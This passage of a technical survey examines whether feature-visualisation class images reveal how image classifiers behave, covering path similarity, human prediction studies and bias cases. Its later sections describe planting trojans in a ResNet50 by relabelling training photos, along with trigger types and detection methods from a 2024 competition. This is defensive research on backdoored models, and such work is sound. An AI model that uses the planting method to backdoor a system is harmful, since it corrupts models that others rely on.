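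The most informative comparison was between CLIP, used as an ImageNet classifier by matching pictures to class names, and a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet. In images found by the search, CLIP classified waffles as "waffle iron", stone bridges as "steel arch bridge", and an ordinary spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". CLIP seems to respond to parts of the class name.

Details that come from the generator alone are sometimes easy to spot. Stable Diffusion is known to draw hands and feet badly, and Augustin and colleagues found the same faults in their pictures for one feature. Missing content is harder to notice. In one edit, Stable Diffusion did not associate the word "Clumber" with a breed of dog and drew a person, and the search could not recover the right animal. A classifier could have a weakness that appears in no class image because the generator cannot draw the pictures that would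 expose it.

Testing on real photographs avoids this dependence on the generator, at least for features already suspected. Augustin and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images, for waffles, arch bridges, spoons on wooden tables and bars in space. CLIP made the same mistakes on the photographs they found. It also labelled 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts "steel arch bridge", so this error does not depend on Stable Diffusion or on which web photographs the search found.

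## Whether a class image predicts how photographs are treated

Classifiers are usually used on photographs, so a class image is most useful when it supports correct predictions about them, as Augustin and colleagues' images of CLIP's mistakes did. Researchers have tested how often class images do this by comparing the activations that synthetic images and photographs cause in a network, and by asking people to predict a network's responses after looking at synthetic images.

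### Path similarity

If a class image for "cat" explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons as photographs of cats do, in the middle of the network as well as at the end. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann et al., 2023) tests this with a measure called path similarity, which compares the activations two inputs cause at each layer.

The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation. Each activation gets a rank within its layer, and the measure is the correlation between the two sets of ranks. It is 1 if the neurons come in the same order for both inputs, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. For example, take a layer with five neurons:

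| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation, photograph | 0.1 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Rank | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Activation, class image | 5 | 40 | 9 | 30 | 12 |
| Rank | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The ranks differ by 1 for two of the neurons, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.9$$

where $d$ is the difference in rank and $n$ the number of neurons. The similarity is high although every activation is at least ten times as strong for the class image. Ranks show which neurons respond most, but they hide exaggeration.

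A correlation of, say, 0.4 means little by itself, because even two photographs of cats differ a lot. Geirhos and colleagues therefore rescaled the result in each layer:

$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{image}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{image}}$ is the average correlation between class images and photographs of the class, $\rho_{\text{same}}$ is the average between two photographs of the same class, and $\rho_{\text{different}}$ is the average between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means that the class image resembles photographs of the class as much as those photographs resemble each other, and a score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph from a different class does.

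They tested Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier also known as GoogLeNet. They picked ten classes at random and made ten class images for each, using the standard wave-based method with random transformations. Comparing all the photographs of all 1,000 classes would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so they compared only a sample of the possible pairs.

The class images scored close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that photographs of a class were about as similar to photographs of unrelated things as to its class images. Similarity rose only in the last third, where the search acts most directly. Two other measures of correlation showed the same pattern.

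A reviewer asked whether the class images failed only because they look unlike the training data. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the baselines with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has newer photographs of the same classes as ImageNet, and NINCO contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. Even in NINCO, photographs of one class were more similar to each other than class images were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers, so unfamiliar content alone does not explain the gap. However, both collections consist of ordinary photographs, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that class images may be much further from the training data than either.

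Low similarity in the early layers is weak evidence by itself. Neurons there respond to edges and colours at particular positions, so even two photographs of cats in different poses have little in common in these layers. The analysis left out layers where the two baselines differed by less than 0.01, but in a layer where they differ by 0.02, the rescaling still stretches that difference to the full range from 0 to 1. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a class image may have different low-level features from a photograph. They base their argument on the later layers, where neurons respond to parts of objects and other complex patterns. In those layers, a good image of a cat should have something in common with real cats.

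A class image can also pass the test without being accurate. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of training photographs in which every cow stands on grass. If a neuron responds only to the grass, a realistic image of a cow on grass would pass without revealing this. Conversely, if a network recognises lawn mowers by the machine alone, the most accurate class image is a mower on a blank background, but adding grass would make the activations more like those of typical mower photographs. The incidental content that a strong distance penalty adds therefore also raises path similarity. Geirhos and colleagues call the test a necessary but not a sufficient condition for a trustworthy image, but the mower example suggests that it may not be strictly necessary either.

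### What the highest-scoring picture leaves open

A better search would not guarantee reliable predictions. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee them if it supplies only a network's highest- and lowest-scoring pictures.

Their theorem treats a unit as a function $f$ that assigns every picture a number between 0 and 1, such as a probability. Pixel values also lie between 0 and 1. The viewer receives the pictures with the highest and lowest values of $f$, and those values. This assumption favours the viewer, because gradient ascent may stop well short of the true maximum. The viewer may then use any rule to predict $f(x)$ for other pictures $x$.

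One very simple rule always guesses halfway between the highest and lowest values, and so is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that knowledge of the two pictures cannot guarantee anything better. For every prediction rule $D$ and every neural network $f$, there is another network $f'$ with the same two extreme pictures and values for which

$$\max_x \big|f'(x) - D(x)\big| \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

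A picture with a single pixel shows why. Suppose the lowest value, 0, occurs at a brightness of 0.2 and the highest value, 1, at a brightness of 0.8. One network might stay at 0 until the brightness reaches 0.5 and then climb to 1 at 0.8. Another might climb from 0 at 0.2 to 1 at 0.5 and stay there. Both fit what the viewer knows, but at a brightness of 0.5 one gives 0 and the other gives 1, so any prediction for that picture is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

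The same limit applies if the viewer knows that the function consists of linear pieces, or that it never falls as pixels get brighter. In these cases no rule is guaranteed to tell even whether a picture's value is closer to the maximum or the minimum. A guarantee requires much stronger knowledge, for instance that the function is constant, or that it is linear and depends on only one pixel value. If the viewer knows that the value changes only slowly from picture to picture, they may be able to tell which extreme is closer.

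This is a worst-case result. It covers trained networks, but Geirhos and colleagues define these as networks that fit some distribution of data as well as possible, and they can choose that distribution to suit the counterexample. Training on real photographs might tend to produce functions for which a class image is a good guide to how photographs are treated. Geirhos and colleagues leave this as an open problem, though they point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that ordinary training could easily learn.

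A penalty can change what the class image reveals. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of many pixels. If the only restriction is the range of pixel values, the best picture sets each pixel to 1 or 0 according to the sign of its weight, so it shows nothing about the size of the weights. With a strong enough penalty on squared distance from mid-grey, the best picture is the scaled copy of the weights described earlier, which reveals them all up to a common factor. Geirhos and colleagues mention that restrictions of this kind could make linear functions predictable. For a deep network, though, one penalised picture does not determine the function's values for other images.

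They also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its synthetic images are misleading while its answers on photographs stay practically the same. They therefore consider such images unreliable for auditing a network that another organisation trained. They recommend using the images to form hypotheses, but not to confirm them.

Tagade and Rumbelow respond that test accuracy has the same weakness as class images, since two networks can agree on every test photograph and still differ on the next one. This is true of any particular photograph, but accuracy on a random sample supports a statistical estimate of accuracy on further photographs from the same source, which a class image does not.

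### Prototype Generation

A more practical reply is to make class images that pass the path similarity test. Tagade and Rumbelow designed Prototype Generation to do this. It changes the pixels directly instead of adjusting waves, while randomly resizing, rotating and shifting the picture. Its loss combines the negative class score with a penalty on large differences between neighbouring pixels.

They chose the strength of these transformations by measuring path similarity. They tried all 125 combinations of five options each for resizing, rotation and shifting on the goldfish class of ResNet-18, and compared the activations caused by the resulting images with the average activations of 100 real goldfish photographs. The best combination scaled the picture by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, rotated it by up to 180 degrees and shifted it by up to half its width and height. Its average similarity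 across layers was 0.564, but the fifth-best combination reached 0.560 with rotations of at most 30 degrees. Path similarity was therefore almost the same whether the search could turn the fish upside down or kept it roughly level.

The loss does not include distance from real data. That distance was used to choose the settings and later to judge the results, but no photograph affects the gradient that changes the pixels. The method uses general restrictions instead, and its high similarity suggests that a distance penalty is not essential for fairly natural activations. Good path similarity would be less surprising for a method like VITAL, which matches the activations of photographs directly and so optimises something very close to path similarity.

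The goldfish photographs qualify the claim in the paper's title that the method is "data independent". Applying the finished settings requires no photographs, but Tagade and Rumbelow needed 100 to find them. The photographs probably had little influence, because a choice among 125 combinations carries at most about seven bits of information, far too little to describe a lawn, and the settings were the same for every class. Goldfish was also not one of the eleven randomly chosen classes in the main test, so that test did not reuse the tuning photographs.

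For each of the eleven classes, Tagade and Rumbelow averaged the activations of 100 photographs. They then measured how similar the class images and individual photographs were to that average:

| Rank correlation with the class average | ResNet-18 | Inception-V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Class images from Prototype Generation | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

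The improvement over the older wave-based method looks large. On ResNet-18, the image for mosquito net scored 0.61 with the new method and 0.33 with the old one, Alaskan malamute 0.53 and 0.22, and flute 0.54 and 0.31. All three images from the old method were less similar to their class average than photographs of other classes typically are. The two methods differ in several ways, so this comparison cannot show how much of the gain comes from working with pixels, the smoothness penalty or the tuned transformations.

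Because ranks ignore the strength of activations, Tagade and Rumbelow also used the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of activations. In the five-neuron example, the rank correlation is 0.9 but the L1 distance is 89.4. By this measure, their class images were closer to the class average than photographs were in 55 of 67 layers of ResNet-18 and 150 of 223 layers of Inception-V1. So in most layers, the images did not achieve the right ranking through greatly exaggerated activations.

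The results did not fully meet the paper's definition of a prototype, which requires the prototype's rank correlation with the class average to be at least as high as that of photographs in every layer. In ResNet-18, this held in 38 of 67 layers.

### Close to the average but not necessarily typical

Tagade and Rumbelow treat a class image's closeness to the average as a sign that it contains features representative of the class. But the average of 100 sets of activations may not resemble the activations of any photograph, just as the peak of a probability density can be unlike almost every sample.

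The other difficulty is that these images are still far from the average. If we treat the published figures as ordinary correlations, the class average accounts for about 0.50² = 25% of the variation in a photograph's activations across neurons, and about 0.54² = 29% for the class images on ResNet-18. These percentages are only rough, because the published figures are rank correlations averaged over layers. The remaining 71% could come from an ordinary background and pose, as it does in a photograph, or from patterns that no photograph contains, and we cannot tell which from similarity to the average.

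It would help to compare each class image with its nearest photographs, or to check whether it differs from the average in the same ways that photographs do. Both checks would test the part of the activations that the average leaves out.

The figures are also not directly comparable with those of Geirhos and colleagues, who compared class images with individual photographs. Averaging removes much of what is specific to each photograph. A better comparison would apply the pairwise test to both kinds of class image.

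### Starting from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) takes a more direct route to natural activations. It starts from a photograph $x_0$ and exaggerates whatever in it activates a chosen class neuron or internal feature. The search maximises

$$f(\tau(x)) - \lambda\,\big\lVert a_l(\tau(x)) - a_l(\tau(x_0)) \big\rVert$$

where $f$ is the activation to increase, $a_l$ contains the activations in layer $l$, and $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise. This is a distance penalty with a single photograph as its reference set. Each step averages the objective over 16 random transformations and applies the same transformation to the changing picture and to the original, so that a shift or crop does not itself count as distance.

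The images look very different depending on which layer the penalty uses to measure distance. When the penalty measured distance in pixels, the search spread faint patterns over the whole picture. When it used a very deep layer, objects unrelated to the original appeared, because many different pictures cause similar activations there. Early layers gave the most useful results, strengthening details already present and leaving most of the background unchanged.

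With a moderate penalty strength, the finished pictures had higher path similarity to photographs of the target class than those photographs had to each other. The paper calls these pictures "supernatural". With no penalty, similarity fell towards that of ordinary synthetic images, while a very strong penalty kept similarity high in early layers but lowered it in later ones. A photograph of the target class passes the path similarity test before the search begins, so only the further rise in similarity is informative. The method also searches over waves, so waves alone are less likely to explain the poor scores of the older class images.

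Natural activations did not prevent misleading pictures. The researchers took a photograph of an iguana and strengthened the classes whose scores the photograph lowered most, including school bus. The iguana began to look like a school bus, so a viewer could wrongly conclude that the network had found something bus-like in the original. The researchers therefore added a mask that shows changes only where a heat map indicates that the original photograph activated the target class. Without the mask, the picture shows what would raise the score if added, which may differ from what the network detected in the photograph.

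### Asking people to predict activations

People have to learn something from a synthetic image, but none of these measurements involves a person. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether such images help people predict how internal units of Inception-V1, each a whole channel, respond to photographs.

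On each trial, participants saw nine images that activated a unit very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. These were either synthetic images or photographs. They also saw two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and had to pick the one that activated the unit more. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

In the first experiment, ten people were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. They were close to chance with no example images, so the synthetic images helped. Participants were more confident with photographs, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. With a single strongly activating example instead of the two sets of nine, the figures fell to 64% and 73%. People who knew convolutional networks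 did no better than the others.

This task favours photographs. Suppose a unit responds to mowers, and most of its top photographs also show grass. Participants who notice only the grass will still usually pick the right photograph, so success in this task does not show that people know which part of a photograph causes the activation. Borowski and colleagues defend the design by arguing that explanations should concern natural inputs, which is reasonable if the goal is to predict responses to ordinary photographs.

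*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* addressed this by asking participants to judge the effect of square patches laid over a photograph. Covering the grass should have a different effect from covering the mower, so participants need to know which one the unit uses. The study tested 323 people recruited online and two of its own authors. Photographs no longer had an advantage, which fits the suspicion that shared surroundings had helped in the earlier task, but synthetic images did not do better than photographs.

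| Task | Synthetic images | Photographs as examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the strongly activating photograph, 10 people | 82% | 92% | near 50% |
| The same task, 23 people | 72% | 91% | – |
| Judge the effect of covering part of a photograph | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

The patch task can show only small differences between methods. Always keeping the main object uncovered scores about 63% without any knowledge of the unit, and the two authors scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants. The patches were also 90 pixels wide, often too large to separate neighbouring details such as a dog's eye and the rest of its face. The study is therefore better evidence against a large advantage for synthetic images than against a small one.

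### More networks and harder choices

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran a much larger version of the task of picking the strongly activating photograph. They tested 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. Participants were roughly 80% accurate when they were given photographs as examples, and synthetic images helped them less for every network on which both were tested.

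Poor search settings could have caused this, since researchers had tuned the usual settings for Inception-V1. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore adjusted the search for each unit until the synthetic images activated it at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. Participants still did poorly with these images, so strong activation does not make an image informative. Participants' confident answers were more often right for almost every network when the examples were photographs, but for two networks at most when the examples were synthetic images.

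The original task uses photographs from the extreme ends of a unit's range. For two versions of ResNet-50, Zimmermann and colleagues made the task slightly harder by using less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell almost to chance when the examples were synthetic images, and it also fell sharply when they were photographs. People who see only extreme examples of either kind seem to learn little about a unit's ordinary responses, even though the activations of these units formed a single smooth distribution with no separate group at the top.

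This is roughly what we would expect from the theorem, since knowing a function's maximum need not reveal its behaviour elsewhere. The above-chance results on the easier task are also consistent with the theorem, because a viewer can still predict some functions well, and the units of trained networks may often be among them.

Synthetic images were significantly more helpful for a robustly trained ResNet-50 than for the standard one. Only Inception-V1 did about as well, and photographs were still far better. The theory of Geirhos and colleagues also predicts more reliable images for functions that change slowly, and robust networks tend to be such functions. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have less helpful synthetic images. Zimmermann and colleagues made no synthetic images for vision transformers because they found no method that they considered justified.

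People's accuracy also differed greatly between units within one network. Using this study's data for 84 units of Inception-V1, Geirhos and colleagues found that people did better on units whose gradient changed direction less in the first few steps of the search (a correlation of −0.36). They describe the finding as preliminary because accuracy showed no relation to a measure of how straight the whole search was.

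### Does natural activity make an image more informative?

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that unnatural paths through the network may explain why photographs help people more than synthetic images do. If so, methods with better path similarity should produce images that help people more.

*Feature Accentuation* comes closest to testing whether a class image predicts how a classifier treats photographs. Its experiment used photographs that activated a feature strongly but differed from the feature's top examples, because a standard example might be a misleading explanation for them. Participants chose which of two similar photographs also activated the feature. They were right 58.4% of the time when shown the accentuated picture as an explanation, 55.9% when shown the top photographs from the dataset, and 50.3% with no explanation.

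The paper reports a significant advantage for accentuation (p = 0.021). But the reported standard error of each average is about 5 percentage points, twice the gap between accentuation and the dataset photographs, so the advantage over photographs looks uncertain. The experiment also did not vary path similarity while keeping the rest of the method fixed. A cleaner test would show people images made with several penalty strengths and check whether their accuracy rises and falls with path similarity.

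The viewer experiments by Borowski, Zimmermann and their colleagues all concern internal units, whereas the path similarity results of Geirhos and colleagues and of Tagade and Rumbelow concern class neurons. The difference affects what a useful test would be. Participants have to work out what an internal unit responds to because it has no name, but anyone told that a class neuron stands for "goldfish" could pick the photograph of a goldfish over one of a lorry without seeing a class image.

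Later studies have included class neurons, with more encouraging results. In the VITAL study, people could often name the class from the image, which shows that they recognise what it depicts but not that they can predict the network's mistakes. The MACO experiment with partly covered photographs comes closer to testing such predictions, and one kind of synthetic image did help people predict a class neuron's response. A class image is most useful when it reveals something that the label does not. For example, Tagade and Rumbelow used one to predict which photographs of academic gowns ResNet-18 would be more likely to misclassify.

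## Finding unintended features: context, bias and planted triggers

Test accuracy cannot reveal that a network relies on an unintended feature if that feature appears in all the test photographs of a class. If every test photograph of a dumbbell also shows an arm lifting it, a network that detects the arm scores as well as one that detects the weights. A class image does not depend on the test set, so it may show the arm.

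### Arms, faces and fair hair

The best-known case comes from *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a post on Google's research blog. Its class images for "dumbbell" contained dumbbells, but with muscular arms attached. The post suggests that the network's training images may never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

The search used only a general restriction, which made neighbouring pixels resemble each other as they do in photographs. This restriction cannot add arms to an image, so the arms in the dumbbell images almost certainly came from the network. A penalty on distance from dumbbell photographs could have added them. The images don't show how much the network depends on arms. It might miss a dumbbell on a rack, or it might recognise that dumbbell easily but give a higher score when an arm is also present. The post reports no test on photographs that would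 distinguish these possibilities.

Tagade and Rumbelow did run such tests, for two classes. Their ResNet-18 class image for "academic gown" prominently showed a lighter-skinned face. They predicted that the network would recognise gowns more often on lighter-skinned people than on darker-skinned ones. To test this, they collected internet photographs of both groups, trying to match them in quality, setting and size. The network recognised the gown on 72.5% of the lighter-skinned wearers and 60% of the darker-skinned ones.

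These figures need some caution. The paper gives 50 photographs per group, so each photograph counts for 2 percentage points and a result of 72.5% is impossible. (Groups of 40 would fit both figures, with 29 and 24 correct answers.) Even with 50 per group, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.725 \times 0.275}{50} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.094$$

The gap of 12.5 points is only 1.3 times its standard error. If the network treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large nearly one time in five. A study would need about 220 photographs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size. Tagade and Rumbelow also report that lighter-skinned people are over-represented in ImageNet's training photographs, which makes the bias plausible, but their test does not establish it.

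Their other test used the mortarboard, the flat cap worn with the gown. Its class image had a much fainter face than the gown's, so they predicted that the network would often mistake a mortarboard for a gown if a face was visible. ResNet-18 correctly classified 92.3% of mortarboards without a face and 70.5% of those with one. None of the photographs with faces contained a gown, yet the average probability of "academic gown" rose from 0.05 without a face to 0.25 with one.

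The paper gives no sample size. If each group had 40 photographs, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 80 tries. The result is also more convincing than the one for gowns because the class images predicted which wrong answer the network would give. However, photographs with a face probably show the cap smaller, or from a different angle, than photographs of the cap alone, and this could also explain the gap. Removing the faces from the same photographs would show whether the faces themselves caused it.

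In the mortarboard case, the class image suggested a hypothesis and photographs tested it. Without the image, it might not have occurred to anyone to sort mortarboards by whether a face was present. The photographs were needed to find out whether the face affected any real classification. Tagade and Rumbelow call their insights data-independent, which is fair for the hypotheses, but the tests depend on data.

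Carnemolla and colleagues went further in 2025 and repaired the fault. One of their examples is a classifier that sorts photographs of celebrities into blonde and not blonde, with few men in the blonde class. After ordinary training, average accuracy was 94.9%, but accuracy in the worst group was 47.7%. They ran their prompt search to find words whose generated pictures activated each class, used CLIP to pick out the photographs that matched those words, and then retrained the classifier with a method that prioritises the group with the worst results.

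| Classifier | Worst group, hair | Average, hair | Worst group, birds | Average, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.7% | 94.9% | 62.6% | 97.3% |
| Retrained, groups found by the search | 91.3% | 91.7% | 90.5% | 92.0% |
| Retrained, true groups supplied | 90.0% | 93.3% | 89.9% | 91.5% |

The bird classifier separates waterbirds from landbirds, and its training photographs mostly show each kind of bird against its usual background. In both tasks, the groups found by the search were about as useful for retraining as the true groups. The search needed no photographs, but the sorting and retraining did.

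Carnemolla and colleagues also had a language model write reports on bias from captions of the generated pictures, but the evidence for these reports is weaker. They trained two classifiers to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties. In one training set, men were over-represented in one age group and women in the other, while the other set had a balance of men and women in both groups. They then compared each report with one based on the training photographs. The similarity was 0.91 to 0.92 for the biased classifier and 0.85 to 0.91 for the balanced one, so a high similarity does not indicate that a report has detected a bias. The people who rated the reports also knew about the bias in advance.

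### Several kinds of example in one class

Failing to find an arm or a face in a class image proves little, because a class can contain several different kinds of picture. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) give the example of "grocery store", where some training photographs show rows of fruit, others a cashier, and others the front of the building from the car park. A single search may show only one of these, or mix fragments of several. They suspected that this mixing was one reason class images look incoherent, since one part of the picture may develop towards a red pepper and another towards a green one.

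Their remedy gives each kind of picture its own search:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through CaffeNet and record the 4,096 features of each in the seventh layer.
2. Compress these features to 50 numbers per photograph, and then to two, so that similar photographs lie close together on a map.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the pixels of the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster.
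5. Start activation maximisation from each average instead of from noise.

The resulting pictures varied far more than those from random starts usually do. The pictures for "bow tie" included a tie on a white background, people wearing ties, and cats wearing them. Those for "fishing reel" included reels beside fish on grass and people fishing at sea, so a viewer who saw only a reel on a white background would have missed the people. The network classified some of the grocery store pictures as "custard apple" or "fig" first and "grocery store" second. Some real photographs in the grocery store class also show little except fruit.

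The ten pictures do not prove that the network distinguishes ten kinds of grocery store. The clustering always returns as many groups as the researcher requests, and each starting picture already contains the blurred layout of 15 photographs. The method also cannot start from a kind of picture missing from the collection, which is a serious gap in a search for unexpected behaviour.

A diversity term avoids the need for photographs. The search makes several pictures at once and pays a cost when they are alike:

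$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_n}\; \sum_i S_c(x_i) \;-\; \mu \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{sim}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here sim measures how similar two pictures or their features are, and $\mu$ sets how heavily the search penalises similarity. Suppose a picture of fruit has a grocery store score of 20 and a picture of a shop front has a score of 16. Two pictures of fruit have a total score of 40 and a similarity of 1, while one of each kind has a total of 36 and a similarity of 0.2. The search selects the mixed pair once $\mu$ exceeds 5. But if an unrelated picture has a score of 2 and no similarity to the fruit, it replaces the shop front once $\mu$ exceeds 70. A diversity term that is too strong therefore adds pictures that have little to do with the class.

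### Trojans as a test with known answers

It is hard to judge how well class images reveal a network's faults when nobody knows what those faults are. Trojans avoid this problem because whoever plants one knows its trigger, which ordinary test photographs seldom reveal. A trojan in effect adds another kind of example to a class. If a smiley face on any photograph makes the network answer "bullfrog", the class now includes bullfrogs and anything with a smiley face on it.

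Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. They did so by training it further on partly altered or relabelled photographs, which lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs by 2.9 percentage points. The trojans came in three types, with four of each:

| Type | Trigger | Example | Success rate of the example |
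|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into a photograph | Smiley face produces "bullfrog" | 95.8% |
| Style | The texture or colouring of the whole photograph | Elephant skin produces "ice cream" | 100% |
| Natural feature | An object that is really in the scene | Fork produces "cicada" | 30.8% |

Natural-feature trojans are the most realistic, because planting them requires only wrong labels. For each one, Casper and colleagues relabelled about 1 in 1,500 photographs. Across ImageNet's training set, that would mean labelling roughly 850 photographs with forks as cicadas, alongside about 1,300 real photographs of cicadas.

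They then tested nine methods of synthesising a trigger, seven from earlier work and two of their own. Some methods made ordinary class images, while others searched for a patch that would make the classifier predict the target class when pasted into many photographs. For each method, 100 people saw ten pictures per trojan and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. With the best method, they chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing.

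The results for class images depended heavily on how the program represented the picture. Two methods maximised the same class neuron. The standard one, which builds the picture from waves, showed no convincing sign of success, but the one that used a small network to compute each pixel's colour from its position was among the best four methods. Casper and colleagues also made images for the ten neurons in the layer below that contributed most to the target class. These helped people less than images for the class neuron, perhaps because no single neuron represents the trigger and most of the ten respond to something else.

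The other three leading methods searched for patches and used an image generator or real photographs. No method helped people find the style triggers. Showing people the pictures from all nine methods together gave the best result overall, though not by a significant margin.

Casper and colleagues tested 16 heat-map methods on photographs that already contained the trigger. Even with this unfair advantage, most struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector.

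They point out that success on this benchmark may overstate how useful a method would be in practice, because networks learn trojans unusually strongly and multiple-choice questions are easier than an open search. With only 12 trojans, the benchmark also can't show that a method which fails has no value.

### The 2024 competition

The same network was used in a public competition from September 2023 to March 2024. Entrants tried to beat the 49% record. They could also try to identify four secret natural-feature trojans, one of which made the network label photographs containing a spoon as "lawn mower" about 24% of the time. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the entries, and MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* gives the ranking.

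| Entry | Place | Secret trojans found | How it suppressed normal class features |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | 1st, new record | 4 of 4 | Penalty on resemblance to the class, and comparison with a clean network |
| FEUD | 2nd | 3 of 4 | Penalty on resemblance to the class |
| TextCAVs | 3rd | 4 of 4 | Comparison with a clean network |
| Prototype Generation | 4th | 3 of 4 | No direct method |

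Tagade and Rumbelow entered Prototype Generation, their method for producing class images with natural activations. They found that maximising the class score tended to hide the trojans behind the stronger features the network had learned from ordinary photographs. For example, an image optimised for "lawn mower" can reach a high score with wheels, handles and grass, so the spoon that acts as the trigger may not appear.

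They therefore replaced the class score with cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their size. This presumably reduced the reward for adding more of the same strong feature. They also added a diversity term, hoping that some of the pictures would show the trigger. Ordinary class features still dominated many of the results, and they concluded that the method would probably need larger batches and careful tuning of the diversity term. Even so, they used it to find three of the four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot and a chair). They guessed that the fourth, a potted plant, was a Christmas tree.

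*TextCAVs* (2024) describes a method that translates words into directions in the network's feature space, without generating images, and measures how strongly each direction affects a class score. To find trojans, its competition entry compared the trojaned network with an ordinary one trained on ImageNet and selected words that had a much stronger effect on the trojaned network. This works well when a clean network is available, but someone who already has one may have little reason to use the suspect network.

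The three entries that suppressed normal class features all finished ahead of the one that did not. This fits Tagade and Rumbelow's explanation, but the entries differed in so many other ways that the ranking only weakly supports it.

### Penalties that push away from normal class features

FEUD and RFLA-Gen2 used a penalty with the opposite sign to the distance penalty discussed so far. They penalised pictures for resembling the target class, so that the search would have to raise the score by other means, such as the trigger.

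FEUD first searches for a patch that makes the classifier likely to predict the target class, while penalising features that resemble those of the class. A second network then describes the patch in words, and a diffusion model uses the patch and the description to generate a clearer image. RFLA-Gen2 trains an image generator to make patches that don't look like the target class but cause the classifier to predict it.

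Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, give FEUD's results for each trigger:

| Type | Share of people who identified each trigger | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley face 82%, clownfish 92%, green star 45%, strawberry 17% | 59% |
| Style | Jaguar 13%, elephant skin 5%, jelly beans 27%, wood grain 5% | 12.5% |
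| Natural feature | Fork 85%, apple 3%, sandwich 88%, doughnut 76% | 63% |

For style triggers, the average is exactly at chance. The jaguar trojan shows one way the method can fail. Its target class was the vizsla, a breed of dog, and FEUD's description of its own patch was a dog standing in grass with a toy. The search had apparently found the target class despite the penalty. For the apple, people did much worse than chance, so the pictures must have led them to a wrong answer.

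*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) explains why such a penalty should help. Many detectors search for the highest score that each class can reach and flag a possible trojan if one class's score is unusually high. But some classes are so easy to recognise that they reach very high scores without a trojan.

Suppose the lawn mower score is $3m + 2s$, where $m$ is the amount of normal mower features in a picture and $s$ is the amount of spoon. The ostrich class has no trojan, and its score is $4o$, where $o$ is the amount of ostrich features. If the feature vector $(m, s, o)$ can have a Euclidean length of at most 1, the highest possible lawn mower score is $\sqrt{3^2 + 2^2} \approx 3.6$ and the highest ostrich score is 4, so the class with the trojan does not stand out. If we forbid the normal features of each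 class, the ostrich score falls to 0, while a picture containing only spoon still has a lawn mower score of 2.

Deep networks do not separate features this neatly, so Yang and colleagues use a penalty instead of a ban:

$$C(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \max\Big(0,\; \cos\big(\varphi(x),\; v \odot \varphi(x_i)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\varphi$ gives the features of a picture, $x_1$ to $x_M$ are a few clean photographs of the class, and $v$ is a list of weights between 0 and 1 that selects the features the classifier needs to recognise those photographs. The cosine is 1 when two lists of features point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common. The search maximises $S_c(x) - \lambda C(x)$, which has the same form as a distance penalty except that $C$ grows as the picture gets closer to photographs of the class. Yang and colleagues report that adding the penalty improved several existing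 detectors on CIFAR-10, on a set of traffic signs and on a small version of ImageNet.

Pushing away from normal class features can reveal a trigger that clean photographs lack, but it is much less suitable for finding misleading context that they contain, such as the arm on the dumbbell. If most clean photographs of dumbbells contain arms, and the classifier uses the arms, then $v$ will include them among the normal features of the class, and the penalty will remove them along with the dumbbell's weights. The same is true of faces above academic gowns.

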